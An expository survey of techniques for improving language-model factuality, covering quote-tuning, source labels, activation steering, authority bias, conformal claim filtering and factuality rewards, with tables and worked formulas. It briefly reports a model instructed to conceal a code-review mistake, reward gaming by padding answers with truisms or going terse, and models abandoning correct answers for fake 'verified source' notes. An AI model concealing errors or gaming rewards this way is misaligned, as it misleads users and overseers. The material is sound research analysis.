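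Song and colleagues try to counter the loss on unsolved questions by rewarding final answers that the model has rarely tried. In the basic version, an answer that has appeared $N$ times earns a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. This helped the model solve more of the training questions but didn't consistently improve its results on new ones, perhaps because the model kept returning to answers already known to be wrong. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a bonus until its fourth appearance and a penalty after that. Another version penalises repeated answers within the current group. Both refinements beat GRPO at almost every number of attempts from 1 to 32, averaged over three training runs.

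Other proposals change the objective more deeply. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward, which a KL penalty can counteract without removing the cause. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that equally good outcomes become equally likely. The rare correct answer in GX-Chen and colleagues' argument would then be as likely as the common one.

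*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) keeps forward KL as the ideal but approximates it within each group of sampled answers, because computing it over all possible answers is intractable. A group can contain only answers that the current model still gives, so the method is better suited to preserving the model's range of answers than to restoring answers it has stopped giving.

Changing the training data might prevent the largest loss of variety in the Olmo models. When the Instruct line moved from two teachers to several sources, it recovered a median of 40% of the variety that the Think model had lost at fine-tuning. Karouzos and colleagues recommend using more teachers for this reason. But the Instruct model lost this gain in the later stages and finished with slightly less variety than Think, so broader data may need to be combined with changes to the later training.

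## Prompts, source labels and internal activations

Filters and reward training depend on a check that accepts or rejects answers. Developers and operators can also steer a model without such a check, by making its text more like text from a source they trust. They can name the source in the prompt, train the model to quote it, label training documents with their origin, or change the numbers that the model computes while it writes. These methods raise accuracy only if the text they make more likely is also more often true.

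### Naming a source in the prompt

The simplest method is to add a sentence to the question. *According to* (Weller, Marone and colleagues, 2023) tested instructions such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" on ChatGPT and other models of the time. The models had no search tool, so they could use only what they learned in training.

The QUIP score is the share of all 25-character runs (about five words each) in a model's output that appear word for word somewhere in Wikipedia. Wikipedia's own pages score 99.9%, and random documents from a large training collection score about 17%. A correct paraphrase can score zero, and a copied phrase counts toward the score even if it doesn't answer the question.

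The table gives some of the results for ChatGPT. Natural Questions contains questions that people typed into Google, and TriviaQA contains trivia questions. The model gave a short answer and an explanation, and the overlap is calculated from the explanation.

| Added instruction | Overlap with Wikipedia, Natural Questions | Correct, Natural Questions | Correct, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 32.9% | 77.8% |
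| Answer according to Wikipedia | 34.3% | 34.8% | 78.8% |
| Use only information attributable to Wikipedia | 37.0% | 33.9% | 76.6% |
| "I found some results for that on Wikipedia. Here's a direct quote:" | 33.8% | 27.6% | 70.1% |
| Use information from Reddit | 26.5% | 31.6% | 75.8% |

Prompts that raised overlap did not consistently raise accuracy. The instruction that raised overlap the most increased accuracy by one point on one test and lowered it by about one point on the other. The prompt worded as if a quotation had been found also raised overlap slightly but lowered accuracy by five to eight points.

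Weller and colleagues found some evidence in favour of quoting. They checked 50 answers by hand in each of four bands of overlap, and found false or invented information in 20% of answers in the lowest band and 6% in the highest. However, the bands contained answers to different questions. Overlap was also higher on questions about people and things that often appear together in the training data, and models answer such questions better anyway, so the fall in errors could come partly from easier questions.

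Naming other sources had similar effects. An instruction to use PubMed, a database of medical research, raised accuracy by 1.4 and 0.7 points on two medical tests. Naming the US tax code raised the answers' overlap with its text from 4.4% to 13.3%, and accuracy on tax cases from 52% to 55%. Naming a source did not increase overlap for smaller models, and some of them quoted less.

### Training a model to quote

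Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, built the same preference into the model with a method called Quote-Tuning. It prepares training data from the model's own answers:

1. The model writes several answers to each of 20,000 questions.
2. A program scores each answer by its overlap with Wikipedia.
3. The program looks for two answers of similar length, one of which overlaps more than the other by at least a set margin. If several pairs qualify, it keeps the pair with the highest average overlap, and if none does, it drops the question.
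4. Direct preference optimisation, the method that the Olmo developers used on pairs of better and worse answers, makes the first answer in each pair more likely relative to the second.

The length rule stops the model from learning to write longer or shorter answers instead of quoting more. Using the model's own answers rather than passages copied from Wikipedia keeps the quotations relevant to the question. No step compares an answer with the correct one.

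The training raised overlap much more than a prompt did. On Natural Questions, the overlap for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model, rose from 34.9% to 54.5%. The best instruction from the earlier study raised it only to 36.2%, and choosing the highest-scoring of 32 answers raised it to 50.4%. The tuned model also quoted more on questions from a Reddit forum, which were not part of its training (41.4%, up from 26.8%). In a separate experiment, overlap rose from 25.7% to 59.2% for a model that continued Wikipedia passages.

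Quoting makes an answer easier to check, which was the researchers' main aim. When asked who had won the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards, the original model named LeBron James but cited four championships instead of a number of awards. In the same sentence, it credited Bill Russell with five of the awards. The tuned model answered Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with six, largely in Wikipedia's words, so a reader can find the matching passage with a text search.

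The change in answer quality is harder to judge. ROUGE-L, which counts word sequences that an answer shares with a reference answer, rose from 22.4 to 24.2 on Natural Questions and fell from 18.8 to 18.3 on the Reddit questions. But the reference answers for Natural Questions come from Wikipedia, so a model that copies Wikipedia's wording will score higher even if its answers are no more accurate.

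TruthfulQA is a better test because its questions are about common misconceptions. The score for answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%. The share of informative answers fell from 92.0% to 89.5%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the model being more likely to decline to answer. Scores on four tests of general ability fell by 0.7 to 1.6 points.

The tuned model's text also became more predictable to another language model, which the researchers count as better fluency. But more predictable text can also be less varied, and none of these measures would show whether the model had stopped giving valid answers that aren't in Wikipedia.

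### Source tags in the training data

A developer can make a source's name more useful in a prompt by showing the model where its training documents came from. In *metadata conditioning*, each document starts with a label such as the name of its website. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) uses these labels for the first 90% of training and leaves them out of the last 10%, so that the model also works without them. The model learns to predict the document but not the label.

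The labels made training more efficient. A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten tests when trained with labels, compared with 55.7% without them. A standard model needed 50% more data to reach the same average. The researchers ran each experiment only once because of the cost.

They then put a website's name before each test question. The two sites in the table are 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, and Fact Monster, a trivia site.

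| Site named before the question | ARC-Easy (science) | ARC-Challenge (science) | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| 4chan | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| Fact Monster | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

Changing only the site name in the prompt changed accuracy by 4 to 7 points, although the model received no new facts. The effect was smaller when the prompt included five worked examples. In that case, adding a suitable site name for each test, often an invented one, raised the average across ten tests by only 0.5 points for the model trained with source labels and 0.1 points for a model trained without them. Naming Wikipedia also made the model produce toxic text less often.

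These results may not mean that the model learned which sites are reliable. Gao and colleagues found the same gain in training efficiency when they replaced each site's name with a random string, so labels that only showed which documents belonged together were enough. They think the model may learn to favour useful sources, but that it may equally just organise its training data better, without any information about quality.

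Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, failed to reproduce Gao and colleagues' gain with the two-stage method, perhaps because they used different data and tests. When they mixed labelled and unlabelled documents throughout training, full web addresses raised the average score on nine tests from 46.7% to 47.8%, but only when the prompt contained worked examples. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found a similar pattern with artificial languages. Training with labels made a model worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt, but helped when the prompt was long enough.

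Fan and colleagues also tried labelling documents with a score from 0 to 5 for educational value, and found no clear benefit in training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that finer quality scores speed up training about as much as web addresses do, while coarse ones make no noticeable difference. A program assigns such scores from the text, so they are another proxy for truth.

An operator can exaggerate a label's effect. Fan and colleagues computed the probability of each next token $x$ with and without the label, then used

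$$p_\gamma(x)\;\propto\;p(x)\left(\frac{p(x\mid\text{label})}{p(x)}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma=0$ the label has no effect, and at $\gamma=1$ it has its usual effect. If the label doubles a token's probability, $\gamma=4$ multiplies the token's probability without the label by 16, before rescaling. With $\gamma=1.5$ and a label for health articles, GPT-4o rated the model's continuations of health prompts 9.1 out of 10, up from 8.0 without the label.

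Higher values of $\gamma$ can make the model's statements false. With a label for personal blogs about fashion, the model continued "Julius Caesar was assassinated because" with "of his taste in makeup" at $\gamma=2$, and with "he wore too much jewelry" at $\gamma=4$. A label for a reputable source can also lead to false statements, and these are less obvious. Given the address of a medical news site, the model wrote that insulin and the X-ray were discovered in Paris, when they were discovered in Toronto and Würzburg. The label made the model more likely to write about medical discoveries, but did not make its claims about them correct.

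### Adding and removing directions

While a model reads and writes, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its *activations*, which it updates in a series of layers. *Activation steering* changes these numbers directly. A researcher collects activations from two sets of text, such as honest and dishonest replies, and subtracts the average of one set from the average of the other. The result is a direction $v$. During later answers, a program adds it to the activations $h$ at one layer:

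$$h'=h+\alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering strength. To suppress a behaviour, the program can instead remove whatever part of $h$ lies along the direction:

$$h'=h-\alpha\,(h\cdot v)\,v,$$

where $v$ has length 1 and $h\cdot v$ measures how far $h$ extends along it. With only two numbers, $h=(3,4)$ and $v=(1,0)$, adding the direction at $\alpha=2$ gives $(5,4)$, and removing it at $\alpha=1$ gives $(0,4)$. Addition moves every activation by the same amount, while removal has no effect on activations that don't extend along the direction. Both require access to the model's internal values, which most commercial services don't give their customers.

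Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out the effect of $\alpha$ for a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. From their definitions, the steered probability of the next token $x$ is

$$p_\alpha(x)\;\propto\;p(x)\,e^{\alpha M(x)},$$

where $M(x)$ is the average log-probability of the token in the first set of texts minus its average in the second. This has the same form as soft reweighting, with $M(x)$ in place of the checker's verdict. $M(x)$ measures how typical a token is of the chosen kind of text, so a false statement in an honest-sounding style can gain as much as a true one.

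A token's probability rises with $\alpha$ as long as its $M$ is above the current average, and falls once the average has overtaken it. Suppose that three tokens have $M$ values of 0, 1 and 2:

| Token | No steering | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M=0$ | 60% | 28% | 1% |
| $M=1$ | 30% | 38% | 13% |
| $M=2$ | 10% | 34% | 86% |
| Effective number of tokens | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

Mild steering widens the range here because it makes rare tokens more likely. Strong steering narrows it, and at high enough strength only the token with the highest $M$ remains.

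Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in real models. They tested eleven models and twelve concepts, including joy, evil, medicine and lying. They prove that at very high strengths, the output of a standard model no longer depends on the prompt. In their experiments at these strengths, the most likely tokens were mostly words associated with the concept. For lying, these included "thieves", "absurd" and "truth".

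They also found that any steering made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. According to the theory, this decline grows with $\alpha^2$ when $\alpha$ is small, so halving the strength cuts it to about a quarter. Steering doesn't necessarily lower accuracy on a particular task, because the best distribution for that task may differ from the one that best predicts web text. To choose a strength, they suggest ruling out values at which the output degenerates, then looking for the strongest effect that keeps the decline in prediction acceptable.

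### Honesty, fluency and general ability

Whether the benefits of steering toward truthfulness outweigh its drawbacks depends on how carefully the developer applies it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues instructed Llama-3.3-70B to conceal a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, then tried to restore honest answers by steering. They compared adding a fixed direction to every token's activations with two methods that change only the activations on the dishonest side of a boundary.

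One of the selective methods measures a token's position $\rho$ along the direction and, if it is below the boundary $m$, moves it to the other side:

$$h'=h+2\alpha(m-\rho)v.$$

At $\alpha=1$, this reflects a token's position across the boundary. If the boundary is at 2, a token at 0.5 moves to 3.5 and a token at 1.9 moves to 2.1. The other selective method moves every token below the boundary to the same target position.

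All three methods made the answers much more honest, with a grading model scoring their honesty at about 62 to 77 out of 100. Coherence stayed at 87 to 89, though the researchers had chosen settings that kept it high. Adding the fixed direction lowered scores on all three tests of general ability, and adding it at higher strengths made those scores collapse. It also produced the most repeated text in conversations of several turns. The mirror method produced the least repetition and best preserved general ability.

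Of the two selective methods, moving tokens to a target improved honesty more but also did more harm to Llama's general ability. It raised the score on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, from 53.6% to 81.2%, while mirroring raised it to 75.5%. General ability fell because tokens from ordinary questions often lay near or below the boundary and the program moved them too. A high score on MASK doesn't show that answers are accurate, because the test measures whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says without pressure. A model that gives the same false answer in both cases counts as honest.

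Two other experiments used TruthfulQA, which does test for false answers. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports that steering improved Llama-3-8B's combined score for truthful and informative answers by about 17%. More than 96% of the steered answers were informative, so the model did not improve just by declining to answer. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports gains for Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B with little change in general ability. This second result is weaker evidence because the experiment used only 81 questions, and some of those were needed to find the steering direction.

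Steering did much worse in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), where its average coherence across many behaviours was 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompts. It worked well for personality traits but poorly for imitating public figures, which requires factual knowledge that steering can't supply as easily as it changes a model's manner.

### Wrong answers from a "verified source"

Prompts, source tags and activation directions can all make a model respond to a source's apparent authority. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions, then repeated each question with a note that attributed a wrong answer to an authority, such as "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]". They counted how often a model that had been right without the note switched to the wrong answer.

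A test on a separate set of 1,024 questions compared the note with the user's claim "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is [X]". The last column of the table shows how much each raised the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Correct answers flipped by the source note | Effect of the user's claim, relative to the note |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% | 1% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 82.9% | 75% |
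| OLMo-2-32B | 82.8% | similar |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% | 26% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.9% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | none |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% | neither had an effect |

The note contained no evidence or named source, yet it flipped 45% to 88% of previously correct answers in seven of the eight models. In the five open models, a hedged version of the note flipped the fewest answers and the "verified" version the most, so the models responded to the wording as well as to the suggested answer.

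Gemini's results show that such deference is not inevitable, but its figure covers only the roughly 77% of its answers that the program could read. GPT-5.4 and Grok show that a model can resist users and still defer to sources. Grok gave almost no extra wrong answers when a user claimed expertise, but the source note flipped seven in eight of its correct answers.

The two cues come from different speakers, and "verified" also sounds more certain than "pretty sure". Kumar and Chopra tried to separate these effects inside the open models. They found one direction from prompts with a wrong source note and another from prompts with a wrong user claim, then removed each in turn. The table shows the change in agreement with the wrong answer, in percentage points.

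| Model | Direction removed | Wrong source note | Wrong user claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen and GPT-OSS, removing the user direction or the source direction mainly affected the model's response to the matching cue, although the two directions were almost parallel. The effects were less separate in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users slightly more than removing the user direction did. In OLMo-2, removing a direction for the model's general assistant persona worked as well as removing the source direction, so the researchers drew no conclusion from that result.

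In a further test, they kept the prompt the same and shifted the activations from the pattern for a source towards the pattern for a user. This closed 55% to 61% of the gap between the two cues in the three models in the table.

Adding a direction for authority could also produce the error without any note. At the strongest setting for each model, this flipped 58.8% of correct answers in OLMo-3.1, 32.7% in GPT-OSS, 19.0% in OLMo-2 and 16.1% in Qwen. Directions made from shuffled labels had no such effect. The rate for Gemma was 10.6% in one run but 1.7% in a repeat run, so Gemma's susceptibility to the note remains unexplained.

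Removing the authority direction reduced agreement with wrong notes on trivia from 42.7% to 5.2% in Qwen, from 82.8% to 53.3% in OLMo-2, from 83.4% to 64.0% in OLMo-3.1 and from 59.9% to 44.0% in GPT-OSS. Gemma's rate barely changed. The size of the benefit is uncertain because results for GPT-OSS on a test of practical reasoning varied widely. After the removal, it still agreed with 73% of wrong notes in the main experiment, but with only about 6% in another set of runs.

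The researchers found no significant loss on 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, or on 200 school mathematics problems. With so few questions, they could not rule out losses of roughly 6 to 14 points, depending on the model. They also did not test whether the models still used *correct* notes. A removal that made a model ignore all sources would pass all these checks, even though the model would lose the accuracy that good sources provide.

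How much deference is useful? Suppose that a model is right with probability $t$ on its own, that a note is right with probability $r$ regardless of whether the model is, and that the model adopts the note's answer with probability $k$ when the two disagree. The notes correct $k\,r(1-t)$ of the answers and spoil $k\,t(1-r)$. Accuracy therefore rises only if

$$r>t.$$

A model that is right 80% of the time becomes more accurate by deferring to notes that are right 90% of the time, and less accurate by deferring to notes that are right 70% of the time. The more it defers, the larger the gain or loss. If both sets of notes are labeled "verified", a model that always responds to that label in the same way will defer too little to the better notes or too much to the worse ones.

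A model could do better by judging how reliable each source is and how well each claim is supported. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark, Learn2Discern, that separates misjudging a source's reliability from judging it correctly but failing to use that judgement. A source can be reliable on one subject and unreliable on another, so even a correct overall rating isn't enough. Kumar and Chopra's notes gave the models no record from which to judge the source, yet most of the models abandoned correct answers.

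Any model trained or prompted to prefer authoritative text can learn to follow the signs of authority without checking whether a claim is supported, and anyone who writes a web page can add those signs. An operator can test for this by changing only a claim's stated source, then keeping the source the same and changing whether the claim is correct. A model that checks support should respond mainly to the second change.

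## Removing doubtful claims from long answers

A long answer usually mixes sound claims with doubtful ones. A filter that accepts or rejects the whole answer either lets the errors through or discards the true claims with them. *Claim-level filtering* deletes the doubtful claims and keeps the rest. It improves accuracy only by removing content, because it can't correct a claim or add a missing one.

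### Splitting, scoring and deleting

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, filtered answers from GPT-4 in four steps:

1. GPT-4 split the answer into separate claims.
2. A program scored each claim for how likely it was to be true.
3. The program deleted every claim that scored below a threshold.
4. GPT-4 rewrote the remaining claims as continuous text.

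Their most promising score was the number of times a claim appeared when GPT-4 answered the same question five more times, counting each answer at most once. Other systems compare claims with documents. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) multiply each retrieved document's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim, and use the highest product as the score. Both scores are only proxies for truth, because a model can repeat a false claim in every answer and a document can closely resemble a claim that it contradicts.

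Suppose an answer makes ten claims, eight of them true. Six true claims score above 0.70. The other four claims are a false one at 0.58, true ones at 0.50 and 0.40, and a false one at 0.30.

| Threshold | Claims kept | False claims kept | Accuracy | Claim recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.35 | 9 | 1 | 89% | 100% |
| 0.45 | 8 | 1 | 88% | 88% |
| 0.60 | 6 | 0 | 100% | 75% |

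A threshold of 0.60 deletes both false claims and two true ones, so accuracy rises from 80% to 100% and claim recall falls to 75%. No threshold can remove both false claims and keep all the true ones, because one false claim scores higher than two true ones. Raising the threshold from 0.35 to 0.45 lowers accuracy slightly, because it deletes a true claim while a false one remains.

Deleting a step from an argument, such as a mathematical solution, can also leave a true conclusion without support, because later steps depend on earlier ones. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) presents a method that accounts for these dependencies and reaches 90% factuality while keeping at least 80% of the claims.

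The same confidence threshold can affect models very differently, so an operator can't choose one just by how strict it sounds. *APTInvestBench* (2026) tested AI agents on investigating cyberattacks, then deleted every claim in their reports with a confidence below 0.9. This preserved 99.3% of the citation coverage in GPT-6-Astra's reports but only 46.4% in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. These figures measure how much cited evidence survived, so they don't show whether the deleted claims were false.

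### How conformal factuality sets the threshold

Mohri and Hashimoto set the threshold with a *calibration set*, questions whose answers people have checked claim by claim. Their method, *conformal factuality*, adapts conformal prediction, a statistical technique that attaches guarantees to the output of any model.

For each calibration answer, the program finds the highest score that any false claim received, which is 0.58 in the example. Any threshold above that score would have removed all the errors from that answer. The program sorts these scores from lowest to highest. If there are $n$ of them and the operator allows an error rate of $\alpha$, it sets the threshold at the score in position

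$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 30 calibration answers and a target of 90%, $k$ is 28.

For a new question of the same kind, the highest score among its false claims is equally likely to fall in any of the $n+1$ positions relative to the calibration scores. The chance that it falls no higher than position $k$ is $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$. Here the chance is 28/31, or just over 90%.

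Under the guarantee, at least 90% of filtered answers will contain no false claim, on average over questions and possible calibration sets. The 90% refers to whole answers, not to the share of true claims in each answer. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 questions into calibration and test halves, the share of error-free answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

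The method assumes that new questions and answers come from the same source as the calibration ones, that the checkers labelled the claims correctly, and that the rewriting step adds no claims. The guarantee would hold however poor the scores were, but with random scores the threshold would have to be so high that few claims would remain.

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. If a model is often most confident about its errors, deleting nearly everything may be the only way to reach the target. A small calibration set can also lead to heavy deletion. With 30 calibration answers, any target above 30/31 (about 97%) makes $k$ equal to 31, but there is no 31st score, so the program has to delete every claim in every answer.

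### How much survives

A filter can keep much of an answer when the accuracy target is moderate. Fewer than a third of GPT-4's biographies were free of errors, and Mohri and Hashimoto's filter raised this to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On mathematics problems, the filter raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points and deleted only about a tenth of the claims.

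Stricter targets remove far more claims. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, as an agent that decides when to search again. They used 60 questions from each of three collections and counted a claim as correct if the model, acting as a checker, labelled it supported. The table shows the share of claims that remained.

| Target | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
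|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 63% | 93% | 98% |
| 90% | 36% | 62% | 70% |
| 95% | 11% | 24% | 43% |

In their earlier study, with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, the filter kept 4% to 31% of claims at the 95% target. Of the filtered answers, 96% to 97% contained no unsupported claim, but this count includes empty answers, which made up 49% to 90% of the total. Among answers with any content left, only 72% to 95% were fully supported. The lowest figure, 72%, was for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, where fewer than one answer in ten had any content left.

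Part of this loss comes from the small calibration set. With 30 answers, a 95% target sets the threshold at the highest of the 30 scores, so one false claim given high confidence determines how much the program deletes from every other answer. A larger set would make the threshold depend less on a single case.

Better scores would help more. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) trained a program to combine four scores, which raised the share of claims kept on medical questions from 24% to 39% at a 90% target. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a small model that checks whether a text implies a claim matched or beat large language models as a scorer, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

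Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, make filtering depend less on a single confident error. They combine several models' estimates of the probability that each claim is true, rank the claims from most to least likely, and keep claims as long as the running product of their probabilities stays at or above the threshold. With probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90, the running products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.83, so a threshold of 0.90 keeps three claims. They report keeping substantially more claims than earlier conformal methods.

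Another option is to choose how much of the answer to keep and let the guarantee vary. When GPT-3.5 answered a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee that the answer contained no errors required deleting almost all of it. Cherian and colleagues' adaptive method kept nearly the whole answer and gave a 63% probability that it contained no errors. The user gets more information but has to decide how to use an answer with that level of certainty.

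### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee can fail when the answers differ from those used for calibration, even if the questions look similar. Chen, Chen and colleagues calibrated filters on claims from GPT-4 and applied them to answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially at strict settings, and it dropped markedly on mathematics. Some scoring methods still met the target, but they deleted many more true claims.

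Another test replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in biographies with plausible false ones. The more claims were replaced, the further the filter fell short of its target. Adding enough similar errors to the calibration set let the filter meet its target again, but left many more answers empty. When the number of errors was underestimated, the filter still fell well short. An operator would therefore need to know roughly how many such errors future answers will contain.

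Even when nothing has changed, a guarantee that holds on average can fail for some kinds of questions. Cherian and colleagues found that filtered answers were substantially less likely to be error-free when their subjects probably appeared less often in the training data. Noh and colleagues calibrate a separate threshold for each group of questions, such as each type of medical question, and prove that the guarantee then holds within every group. However, each group needs its own calibration answers, and small groups get stricter thresholds, which remove more content.

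### Training a model to meet a requested accuracy

Filtering each answer after the model writes it takes extra computation and can make the text less fluent. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to write at an accuracy level the user requests. They used Mistral-7B, a small open model, and tested it only on biographies.

The model first wrote biographies without an accuracy target, and GPT-4 split them into claims. For each claim, the researchers asked Mistral whether it was true and used the probability of the word "True" as its confidence. A program then deleted claims, starting with those with the lowest confidence, until Wikipedia supported the required share of the rest. GPT-4 joined the remaining claims into a paragraph. Repeating this for targets from 10% to 100% produced 3,302 training examples, each pairing a requested accuracy with a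 biography that met it.

Claims were deleted in order of Mistral's confidence, lowest first, and Wikipedia determined when the deletion stopped. A true claim with low confidence would therefore be deleted before a false claim with high confidence, and the model also learned from those deletions.

The table shows how often biographies of 183 other people reached the requested accuracy.

| Requested accuracy | No instruction | Instruction only | Instruction and training |
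|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

At the strictest setting, 23.6% of the trained model's outputs contained only verified facts, while the untrained model produced no such outputs with or without the instruction. The trained model didn't follow the requested accuracy closely. It reached 90% accuracy almost twice as often when asked for 100% as when asked for 90%, so a user who needed 90% would do better to ask for 100%.

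It is harder to tell how much information the outputs kept, because the paper defines *informativeness* in two ways. In the introduction, it means the number of verified claims relative to the length of the output, but in the description of the metrics, it means the number of all claims, true or false. Under the second definition, adding a false claim makes an answer more informative. Gong and colleagues report that the trained model generally gave more information than the untrained one at the same accuracy, though the gap was not large.

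### Rewards for factual long answers

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for accurate answers, but accuracy alone is a poor reward. Suppose a model can write either five claims, all true, or 25 claims, 19 of them true. The short answer is 100% accurate and the long one 76%, so the short answer earns a higher reward even though the long one contains almost four times as many true claims. Adding vague text can also raise the reward. If eight of an answer's ten claims are true, adding ten truisms raises its accuracy from 80% to 90% without correcting either error.

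Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found a further problem in early experiments. When they asked a model who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and followed this with many correct facts about immigration law. They designed a reward with three parts:

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\ln(1+F)+\mu B .$$

Here $T$ is the number of claims and $F$ is the number that web search results support. $B$ is 1 if a judging model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ control how much detail and relevance count, respectively. Without the $B$ term, the five-claim answer earns 0.85 and the 25-claim answer earns 0.76 at $\lambda=0.01$. At $\lambda=0.1$ they earn 1.01 and 1.03, so the longer answer scores slightly higher.

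The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with different versions of the reward. The table shows the results averaged over six tests, and the last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Accuracy | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
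| Accuracy and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding accuracy alone didn't reduce the number of supported claims in this study, although the researchers warn that it often makes answers shorter. It did make the answers worse by including less relevant facts. Rewarding detail as well raised both accuracy and the number of supported claims, but GPT-4o rated the answers even lower. Counting true claims is therefore not enough to keep answers useful. The researchers' main model was rewarded for accuracy and relevance but not for detail. They relied entirely on automated checks.

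*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. An answer gets 1 if a checking model finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. Adding ten truisms to an answer with two errors leaves its reward at 0.

An all-or-nothing reward could still favour short answers, since each extra claim adds another chance of an error. A KL penalty for moving away from the original model counteracts this. With a weak penalty, one model learned to give very brief, uninformative answers, while a stronger penalty preserved the detail.

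For Qwen3-8B, this training reduced the average number of claims in a biography from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. These averages don't show whether the model kept the same correct claims. Rewarding the model for the share of its claims that were supported reduced errors in long answers almost as much. But it lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 54.7 to 42.2, while the all-or-nothing reward lowered it to 53.9.

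The two rewards also treat obscure claims differently. A claim that no retrieved page mentions, whether true or invented, passes a check for contradictions but fails a check for support. The contradiction check therefore keeps some valid answers that the support check would reject, but it risks letting fabrications through.

Neither check identifies which facts are missing. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bases its reward partly on a checklist of facts prepared before training, so it can penalise omissions. It also penalises excessive length.

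### Declining to answer

Once a filter has deleted every claim, the system has in effect declined to answer, which is known as *abstention*. With the same values as for the journal filter (1 for a true claim, 0 for silence and $-c$ for a false one), a claim with probability $p$ of being true is worth keeping when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If an error does as much harm as a true claim does good, the system should keep claims that are more than 50% likely to be true. If an error does nine times as much harm, the cutoff is 90%. This rule works only if the probabilities are reliable.

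GPT-6 Luna's results on Natural Questions show the trade-off for whole answers. The table converts Rehman and Yeh's percentages into approximate outcomes for 100 questions.

| Target | Fully supported answers | Answers with an unsupported claim | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| 80% | 62 | 17 | 21 |
| 90% | 43 | 8 | 49 |
| 95% | 15 | 2 | 83 |

The 80% target halves the number of faulty answers and loses about three good ones. Raising the target from 90% to 95% avoids six more faulty answers but loses 28 good ones, so it is worthwhile only if the harm from a faulty answer is nearly five times the benefit of a good one. This comparison overstates the filter's benefit, because an answer reduced to a single supported claim still counts as good.

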